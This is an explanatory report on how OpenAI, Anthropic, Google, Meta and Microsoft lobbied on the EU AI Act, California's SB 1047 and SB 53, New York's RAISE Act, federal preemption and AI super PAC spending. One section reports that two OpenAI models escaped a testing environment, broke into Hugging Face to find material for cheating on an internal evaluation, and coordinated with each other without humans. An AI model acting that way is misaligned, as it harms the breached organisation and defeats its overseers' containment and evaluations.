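Microsoft's position in Europe is the hardest to reconcile with what it told Washington. Commission minutes from March 2023 record Microsoft asking for rules on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). IBM took the same view when it opposed licensing at Altman's hearing. In May, Microsoft published its plan to license frontier models in the United States. But during the final European negotiations, which began in June, it sent governments papers asking them to remove references to independent experts from the duties on foundation models and to exempt models that were not on the market.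 In September, Smith told the Senate that external experts should test a frontier model before release, and his proposed licence would have applied from the start of a large training run.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, chose quotations that suited its campaign, but they are Microsoft's own words. Microsoft's best defence is that the European draft covered far more models than the company's American plan. In October 2023 it asked the negotiators to concentrate on "only the most capable category of models", which matches that plan. But a disagreement about scope does not explain its objection to independent experts.

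Google and Meta were more consistent, since neither had asked for licensing anywhere. Google wanted the Act to cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. When negotiators considered a top tier of duties for advanced models, Google urged them to reject it and compared it to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the finished car. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of the Act's articles.

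The firms did not get everything they wanted. The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose models (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024, *Comparative Global AI Regulation*). It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and puts additional safety and security duties on its developer. That threshold is a tenth of the usual American figure and was reportedly a compromise between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

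### What SB 1047 required

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Unlike other state AI bills, which dealt with misinformation or discrimination, it regulated how developers build and test models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). It covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Its aim was to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

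By August 2024, after many amendments, a developer of such a model would have had to:

- write a safety and security protocol and tell the public honestly about it
- test whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm
- be able to shut the model down
- take "reasonable care" to prevent a catastrophe
- undergo an audit and send the state attorney general a statement of compliance
- protect whistleblowers

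The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules, and could seek a court order before any harm happened. Companies that rent out computing power would also have had to identify large customers.

SB 1047 did not require licenses, so in that respect it was weaker than what Altman and Smith had recommended to the Senate. Summaries of the dispute are often unclear about this. The Future of Life Institute, for example, lists licensing among the requirements that Meta opposed in SB 1047. The companies' own letters are more reliable than these summaries.

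### OpenAI's letter on SB 1047

OpenAI took no public position for months. On 21 August 2024, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter with "OPPOSE" in the subject line. OpenAI (2024) argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to manage. It said that California would compete with those agencies for a small number of specialists, and that states could deal with other subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

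Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right. OpenAI objected to giving enforcement powers to the attorney general and a new state board, but it did not argue that any of the duties on developers was too heavy or badly designed, and it supported the bill's aim of safe development.

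A company can consistently want a strong federal law and oppose a state one, and Altman had proposed a national agency in 2023. So it matters which federal measures OpenAI offered as alternatives. It named three bills in Congress that it had endorsed. As the letter describes them, one would give the US AI Safety Institute a legal basis, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. None of the three would have imposed requirements on frontier developers. Kwon praised President Biden's executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments but did not mention licensing, which OpenAI had recommended to the Commerce Department fourteen months earlier.

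The letter also shows that OpenAI had changed its argument while Biden was still president. Kwon, writing to a Democratic state senator, warned of "a patchwork of state laws" and said that a federal framework would help the country keep its advantage over China. These were also the main arguments in OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the Trump White House. Given the timing, the company more likely adopted them because a state was about to regulate it than to please a new administration.

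Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Lovely (2024) pointed out in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* that SB 1047 applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a developer could not have escaped it by moving its headquarters to Texas.

### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic wrote two letters about SB 1047, and they give different impressions of its position. In the first, on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told a committee chair in the California Assembly that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It promised to support the bill if legislators made all its proposed changes and said it might or might not if they made only some.

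Anthropic wanted developers to publish a safety protocol but did not want the state to prescribe or enforce what was in it. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer had no protocol, did not follow it or lied about it, or if there was an imminent and catastrophic risk to public safety. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Anthropic called this approach deterrence. It also asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, a new state regulator, and the checks on cloud customers, and to give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

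Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. It had spent months writing its own policy and still found many ambiguities the first time it applied the policy to a product. A regulator with less experience, it reasoned, could easily impose the wrong measures on everyone. This is a serious argument, but it led Anthropic away from the compulsory tests that Amodei had recommended to the US Senate a year before. The letter cites his testimony on the dangers of AI but omits this recommendation. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would have used a test similar to its earlier wording on imminent risk to decide when the government could block a model.

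The legislature accepted about half of what Anthropic wanted. It dropped the Frontier Model Division, although it gave some of the division's powers to another agency, and it narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic thought the burden on companies like itself was manageable. It still worried that officials would overreach, particularly through audits and court orders, and it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

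The two letters of 21 August differ most clearly on Congress. Amodei accepted that federal law might in theory be the best way to handle catastrophic risks, but feared that Congress would not act in time. He expected AI to be capable of serious misuse in perhaps one to three years. More than two years later, Congress still has not passed a frontier AI law. He also predicted that stricter rules, like those for aircraft, might make sense in as little as two or three years, and by June 2026 he was asking for them.

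Critics at the time thought Anthropic had weakened the bill. Lovely, who regarded Anthropic as the most safety-oriented of the leading firms, quoted a Vox report that the company's first letter had disappointed safety groups. A researcher at a top AI company told him that safety colleagues were "annoyed" by the letter. Their complaint fairly describes what the letter asked for. Anthropic could reply that a narrower bill had a better chance of becoming law, and SB 53 became law the following year, which gives that reply some support.

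### Google, Meta, Musk and the trade groups

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 outright. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar argument to Meta, but The Markup attributes this wording to Google.

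Meta's objections were more specific. In a June 2024 letter to Wiener, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused him of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because industry and governments had not yet agreed how to test models for safety. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* also quotes his complaint of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta feared that developers would stop releasing models openly if they could be held responsible for what others did with them. Wiener partly addressed this concern by amending the shutdown requirement to clarify that it did not cover copies other people had downloaded.

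Musk was the only leader of a major developer who plainly recommended the bill. He posted on X in August 2024 that California "should probably pass" it, called this "a tough call" and said he had argued for AI regulation for more than 20 years. The short post is weaker evidence than the letters other firms sent to legislators on company letterhead, because it gave Musk's own view and did not discuss any of the bill's provisions. Still, Musk went further than Anthropic did, and the bill would have applied to xAI if the company trained models as large as Musk wanted.

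A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral on the bill but would prefer a national law. Eleven months earlier, Smith had gone much further in the Senate by supporting licensing, a stricter measure than the bill.

A firm's own letters also don't show all of its influence, because trade groups lobby for their members. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which opposed SB 1047, so Anthropic was helping to fund opposition to a bill it thought was probably worth having. Membership lets a company stay neutral or mildly favourable while its association makes the harsher case. It does not prove that the company agrees with everything the association does, and associations often take the position of their most hostile members. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which wrote to Newsom for a coalition of business groups, called parts of the bill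 "industry-killing" and said no amendment could have fixed it. None of the leading developers used language that strong in their own letters.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He pointed out in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California (Office of the Governor of California, 2024).

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a more workable approach. They published their final report in June 2025, and Senator Wiener drew heavily on it for a new bill, SB 53. His office presented the bill as a way to write the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law. It required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it left out SB 1047's provisions on audits, shutdown and liability for catastrophes.

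Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature's final vote. This is stronger evidence of support than praise for an enacted law would be, because the bill could still have failed and Newsom had vetoed its predecessor. But Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. The company already published a safety framework, and two months earlier it had proposed a very similar law. In 2024 it had also requested the 15-day deadline that SB 53 set for most incident reports.

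The bill also lacked the stronger incentives that Anthropic had described as essential. Amodei had told Newsom in 2024 that transparency alone might let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He also wanted incentives such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 penalised companies for breaking its disclosure rules but created no new liability of that sort. Anthropic still accepted the bill, which contained the part of its programme that could pass.

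OpenAI wrote to Newsom about a month before Anthropic's endorsement. In its public account of the letter, dated 12 August 2025, OpenAI (2025) did not name SB 53, although the bill was then before the legislature. It asked California to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed either a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI or the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both of which OpenAI had signed.

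A company could in principle have met its obligations under a bill like SB 53 by submitting models for national security capability tests under a voluntary CAISI agreement, without ever publishing the framework that was the main point of the bill. The letter repeated the bargain that OpenAI had offered the White House in March. It is also odd that OpenAI proposed the EU's code as a way to comply, given its lobbying on the Act behind the code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta's chief lobbyist said in early 2025 that his company would not sign the code without significant changes, so OpenAI was at least offering something that not all its rivals would accept.

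The rest of the letter combined the patchwork and race arguments. OpenAI suggested that the United States might have lost the Space Race if state rules had held up work on the transistor, and wrote that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit from the confusion those laws caused their American competitors. It also warned about the burden on start-ups, but SB 53 as enacted requires a framework only from developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

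Nine days after OpenAI published the letter, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

New York's RAISE Act is another example of lobbying without a company's signature. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, leaving Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, veto it or negotiate changes. Two trade groups with ties to Google and Meta, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed it, and the latter formally asked Hochul for a veto. The Future of Life Institute counts this as opposition by Meta. That is a reasonable inference, since Meta is a founder of Tech:NYC, but it is weaker evidence of Meta's priorities than the detailed letter Sherman signed on SB 1047.

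Most of what is known about OpenAI's part in the negotiations comes from an opponent. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said that the company had weakened the RAISE Act by pressing Hochul to bring it closer to California's law, and that it had consistently worked to weaken both SB 1047 and SB 53. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*, which reports these charges, notes that OpenAI had subpoenaed Calvin over his work on SB 53, so he is not a neutral source. But in an interview for the same article, OpenAI's Lehane did not dispute that the company had shaped the RAISE Act and SB 53, and said that its lobbyists had been particularly successful working through the governors' offices. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

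### Reverse federalism and Illinois

By spring 2026 the industry's campaign for federal preemption was struggling, and OpenAI had adopted a second strategy, which Lehane calls reverse federalism. If Congress will not set a national standard, the plan is to persuade several large states to pass matching laws, giving developers effectively one set of rules that Congress can copy later. Lehane said he took the idea from the technology industry's work on privacy, where lobbyists helped pass nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Politico pointed out that privacy advocates regarded many of those laws as gifts to the industry.

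Under this strategy, all 50 states could pass matching laws, which would avoid a patchwork without federal preemption. The strategy also gives a company a reason to support state laws that it would not have chosen. Lehane told Politico that California, New York and Illinois were going to regulate AI anyway, and that the only question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. A company's endorsement in that situation shows which of the likely laws it prefers, but not whether it would rather have no law at all.

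In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 2026), Lehane said the matching laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warned states against "policy creep" beyond this list and against taking on national security risks or highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts should handle. Reverse federalism therefore sets a maximum for state laws as well as a minimum. A state that wanted to block a dangerous model, for example, would depart from the common standard. OpenAI cannot legally enforce the maximum, but it can oppose a bill that exceeds it.

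Audits are the most interesting item on the list because California and New York had not required them. Illinois's SB 315 did, and OpenAI endorsed it in May 2026. Calvin told Politico that he had expected the company to push for a version without audits and was pleasantly surprised. He called its earlier work in the states "extremely reactive and haphazard" and thought Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. Calvin had fought the company for two years, so his praise is better evidence than anything OpenAI wrote about itself. The endorsement is also the clearest case of OpenAI supporting a requirement that went beyond existing state law before the legislature had finished with the bill.

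Anthropic's role in Illinois is less clear. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*, it was reportedly supporting a competing bill. Two firms that both wanted Illinois to regulate frontier AI could still disagree about what the law should say, which a count of endorsements would not show.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a secure testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement. The following month OpenAI reported that Astra, a model still in development, might now be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks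 by itself, and the company paused some internal work on it.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. SB 53 mainly required developers to publish plans and to report harm after it happened. The Hugging Face break-in showed that a model could attack another organisation before its developer had finished testing or released it. A rule tied to public release would miss such an attack.

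OpenAI made the request voluntarily, a year and nine days after its letter to Newsom, with no pending bill to head off. But the company also had a commercial interest in it. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law requiring them of everyone would impose similar costs on its competitors. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules could form a "moat" that protected established firms, though he thought they might be necessary. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but start-ups often could not. The effect of a stricter SB 53 on small firms would depend on whether legislators kept the $500 million revenue threshold.

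### Did OpenAI support SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

When Lehane called on Congress for mandatory national rules in his post of 9 September 2026, he wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The dated record of OpenAI's position is different for each law.

| Law | OpenAI before passage | OpenAI after passage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, signed September 2025) | Asked Newsom in August 2025 to accept federal agreements or the EU code as compliance; lobbied against the bill, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez | "Ultimately endorsed" it, in Gizmodo's words; asked for stricter rules in August 2026 |
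| RAISE Act (New York, signed December 2025) | Pressed Hochul to align it with California's law, according to Calvin | Praised it in July 2026 as proof that other states could adopt California's approach |
| SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Endorsed it in May 2026, including mandatory audits | Praised its audit requirement in July 2026 |

Lehane's claim is accurate for SB 315, but for the other two bills it is true only of the period after the important decisions. His post does not mention that OpenAI asked for a way around California's requirements in 2025, or that it reportedly tried to narrow New York's. His defenders could say that it is normal lobbying to negotiate a bill down to something acceptable and then support it, and that Anthropic did much the same with SB 1047. Unlike OpenAI, though, Anthropic published its demands, said what it would do if legislators met them, and gave its revised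 view before Newsom decided.

The endorsement of SB 53 also undermines the reason OpenAI gave for opposing SB 1047. In 2024 it argued that the federal government should regulate chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI, but SB 53 covers the same risks and has a state government enforce the rules. OpenAI may have come to accept state law as second best when Congress failed to act, as Lehane explains it. Or its real objection to SB 1047 may have been to the bill's stronger duties, with federal authority an easier argument to make in public. Kwon did not discuss those duties in the 2024 letter, so it does not show which explanation is right.

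Lehane announced support for four more California bills in the September post. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. SB 1119 would require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that children use. AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders, to make AI-assisted biological weapons harder to develop.

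All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could not change any votes or the text. It could still influence Newsom, who could veto them as he had vetoed SB 1047. But an endorsement at that stage lets a company associate itself with a bill after others have done the difficult work of passing it. As Lehane described them, only SB 1119 would put new duties directly on a company like OpenAI. The others would regulate auditors, assessors and gene-synthesis firms.

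He was more open about these bills than about SB 53. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them in the past but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

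## Lobbying and election money in the fight over federal preemption

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI endorsed an Illinois law on frontier AI and praised similar laws in California and New York. Meanwhile, a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was supporting candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates. Whether these efforts conflict depends partly on what preemption would have involved, and preemption proposals changed substantially between 2025 and 2026.

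### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's budget bill in May 2025. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Laws that made it easier to use AI were exempt. "Automated decision systems" covers far more than frontier models, so a state could have been unable to enforce its rules on tenant-screening software as well as its rules on catastrophic risk.

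In the Senate, Cruz tied the moratorium to a federal programme that pays states to extend broadband (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *June 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This made the moratorium a condition of funding, which suited a budget bill because Senate rules restrict such bills to spending and revenue. Cruz later agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

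Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban once he had lost, as did other Republicans who still wanted to override state laws. The senators rejected a long ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them.

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Microsoft's lobbying went further than Smith's statement to Cruz in May that many details remained open. In March the trade group TechNet had asked for a narrower, temporary ban.

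Amodei opposed the moratorium in a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing too quickly for anyone to plan ten years ahead. He warned that the country could end up with neither state action nor a national policy. He proposed a federal transparency standard instead, and accepted that it could replace state laws once Congress adopted it. His objection was therefore to preemption without a federal standard. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026, which would override some state laws, is consistent with that position.

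### The executive order of December 2025

Bloomberg Government reported in August that the industry had resumed its campaign within weeks, after five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws. Republicans in Congress tried again in November to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill, but could not get the votes.

Trump signed an executive order on 11 December. He told the White House science office to recommend a law preempting state laws that conflicted with his AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). He also directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband money, which revived part of Cruz's plan without a vote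 in Congress.

The order also gave federal agencies ways to pressure states. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement on chatbots. The FTC warned that a company designing a chatbot to avoid discriminatory outputs might break federal law, and cited Colorado's AI anti-discrimination law as a rule that could expose companies to this risk, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. A company that could not obey both Colorado's law and the FTC could argue in court that federal law displaced the state law. For that argument to succeed, a judge would have to accept the FTC's reading of a statute that Congress wrote long before chatbots existed.

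### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws that specifically regulate AI model development. States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

According to Roll Call, Trahan's office identified some of the state laws that the draft would preempt, including a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The office said the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal rules.

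In exchange, the draft would have imposed these federal duties, which the Future of Privacy Forum compares with state law:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year.
- Smaller frontier developers, down to $50 million in revenue, would also have to publish a report when they released a new model.
- Developers would report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
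- The largest developers would hire a licensed private verifier to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate, at first within a year and then every six months.

Under the draft, violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The Forum thinks this may be weaker than the state penalties, since the state laws do not clearly cap the daily total. But the draft would have required outside audits, which California and New York did not, so it would have added a substantial duty for developers in those states while removing some others.

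#### How the companies responded

TechNet welcomed the draft as a contribution to the debate. Its president, Linda Moore, wanted "clear national rules" instead of a patchwork of conflicting state regulations, but committed the group only to joining further discussions. This wording suited TechNet's members, who disagreed about how strict the national rules should be.

OpenAI's June blueprint, published two days before the draft, proposed the same basic exchange of federal duties for preemption, but on different terms. OpenAI wanted a mandatory CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, while the draft made federal testing voluntary. OpenAI proposed annual audits, and the draft required outside assessments every six months. OpenAI also asked Congress to preempt only state laws aimed at frontier risks, whereas the draft would have displaced California's rules on training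 data too.

Anthropic took a different approach in the states. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told Politico that the company was "looking for legislation that meaningfully raises the bar on safety". According to Lau and colleagues, it had backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and was the first major laboratory to endorse Illinois's SB 315. That endorsement suggests that any support it gave to a competing Illinois bill did not last. A three-year ban on state laws about model development would have stopped this strategy, unless the federal standard was at least as strong.

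The draft also had opponents on both sides. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group had already begun advertising against it in Trahan's home state. The White House wanted preemption but was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Weakening those requirements to please the White House would have made Democrats less likely to accept preemption.

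#### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan revised the proposal for seven weeks and introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They narrowed preemption to the catastrophic-risk subjects that the federal rules cover. The change persuaded Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the draft, to endorse the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal duties on frontier developers | Outcome |
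|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years (later five) | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Disclosure, incident reports and outside assessment | Sponsors rewrote its frontier provisions |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting | The same subjects, with tiers by developer size and a power to suspend models | Not enacted by early December 2026 |

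Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Representative Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* includes his comment in a collection of favourable responses, though several come with reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, because otherwise there could be a period when neither applied to developers. The supporters Trahan quoted came from think tanks and advocacy groups, not frontier developers. A company that privately liked the bill could still have kept quiet to negotiate changes or avoid annoying the White House.

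The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor. Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill in November, but Congress had not passed it by early December.

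### Company money and personal money

The AI industry puts money into politics in several ways, and the disclosure rules differ. Companies report what they spend on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. Super PACs report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Some non-profit advocacy groups can campaign on issues without naming their donors. Executives can also give personally, which makes it harder to tell whether a donation reflects their own views or their company's.

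Lobbying spending is the most direct measure of a company's own effort. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000, and each company spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta was already spending far more, with a total above $24 million in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so Meta's includes privacy and children's safety as well as AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both built serious lobbying operations after 2023, though Anthropic did not support the moratorium.

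Large-scale election spending began in August 2025, when Leading the Future, a network of committees, launched with $100 million. Its main backers were Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to Fortune (2025), it would support friendly candidates from both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, and its approach to regulation matched that of David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto adviser.

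The largest known gifts, with some smaller ones for comparison, were:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million each in 2025 | Personal |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc., a super PAC supporting Trump | $12.5 million each in 2025 | Personal |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million each | Accounts differ |
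| Anthropic | Non-profit associated with the Public First network | $20 million, reported in July 2026 | Company |
| Dario Amodei | Public First network | $1 million | Personal |
| People listing OpenAI as their employer | Three candidates who favoured AI regulation | About $220,000 | Personal |

Gizmodo reported the Brockman figures from FEC records. Sources disagree about who gave the $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* attributes it to the firm's two founders, while Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, attributes it to the firm. The Center for Political Accountability (2026) reports that the main committee had raised nearly $76 million by mid-2026. The Brockmans supplied about a third of that total, and almost all the rest came from Andreessen Horowitz or its founders.

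Anthropic's $20 million gift went to Public First Action, a non-profit associated with a rival network that supports tighter regulation. Anthropic stipulated that the group could not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. This keeps Anthropic's money out of election advertising, but the gift can free up more of the group's other funds for campaigns. Sledge mentions no such restriction on Amodei's own $1 million.

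Meta used company money more openly. In August and September 2025, it set up one committee for California, called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and another for state races around the country, called the American Technology Excellence Project. It planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the effort. Electing sympathetic state legislators is an alternative to preemption, because they would not pass strict AI laws for Congress to override. The plan was consistent with Meta's stated position, since the company had opposed such laws throughout.

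Combined totals can hide who gave the money and which side it supported. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), for example, counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated groups before the midterm elections. The figure is useful for showing the industry's combined influence, which is the Center's concern, but it includes both Anthropic's money supporting regulation and Andreessen's money opposing it. The Center also lists OpenAI among the donors, although OpenAI denies giving any company money to super PACs, candidates or campaigns.

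### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, the New York State Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was seeking the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By Sledge's count from FEC records, the two rival networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, about 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on 2026 primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June.

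One defeat does not show that the money decided the race, especially with large sums on both sides. Bores thought the spending had helped draw attention to AI as an issue. The campaign may still have been a warning to other legislators of what could happen if they sponsored a similar bill. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, traces this strategy to the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund for the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who wanted to regulate the industry.

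Leading the Future became more cautious before the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million in cash across its network, according to Sledge's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs went to contested general election races. Claypool thought the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and feared for their jobs.

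Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes it harder to trace from the filings what the committee's money paid for. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. The routing does not affect what is known about Brockman's gift.

### Is Brockman's money OpenAI's?

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It said that Brockman and his wife had acted in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directed Leading the Future nor could see into its operations. The company wrote, "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views."

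The reported filings don't contradict the claim about donations. The claim of distance from the network is weaker, because Lehane was among those who advised on setting it up, and people in AI policy believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Transformer asked both organisations about this, and neither denied it. OpenAI said that Lehane had been consulted at the beginning but was not currently involved.

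Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, a non-profit that is affiliated with Leading the Future and does not have to name its donors. On 3 May he told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said that the corporate funders "all have a say", although they dealt directly with Leading the Future's leaders, who funded his group.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffat, made all the decisions. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman, whose money could have reached him through Leading the Future. His message would then be consistent with both denials about funding, but it would still conflict with OpenAI's claim that it has no influence.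 If he was describing the arrangement accurately, at least one person running the campaign thought OpenAI had some influence over it.

OpenAI's employees had similar doubts. They pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify the relationship, and some welcomed the June statement because they could show it to congressional staff. In July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC opposed to Leading the Future. The Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly 1% of what Leading the Future had raised.

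Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife would give another $25 million in early 2026, but they never did. Ten days after OpenAI's statement, he told staff in an internal message that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and that he had no plans to give more, as Stan reports from a New York Times story. He did not announce this publicly. His decision supports the view that the money was his to give or withhold, but he explained it by the effect on OpenAI, which shows how hard it is to separate a company president's personal donations from the company.

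### Did OpenAI's spending match its position?

In 2025, there was little conflict between OpenAI's lobbying and the industry's election money. OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws, and the super PAC Leading the Future and its affiliate Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for it. The two began to conflict when OpenAI changed its approach to the states while the super PAC kept spending against candidates who wanted strict AI laws.

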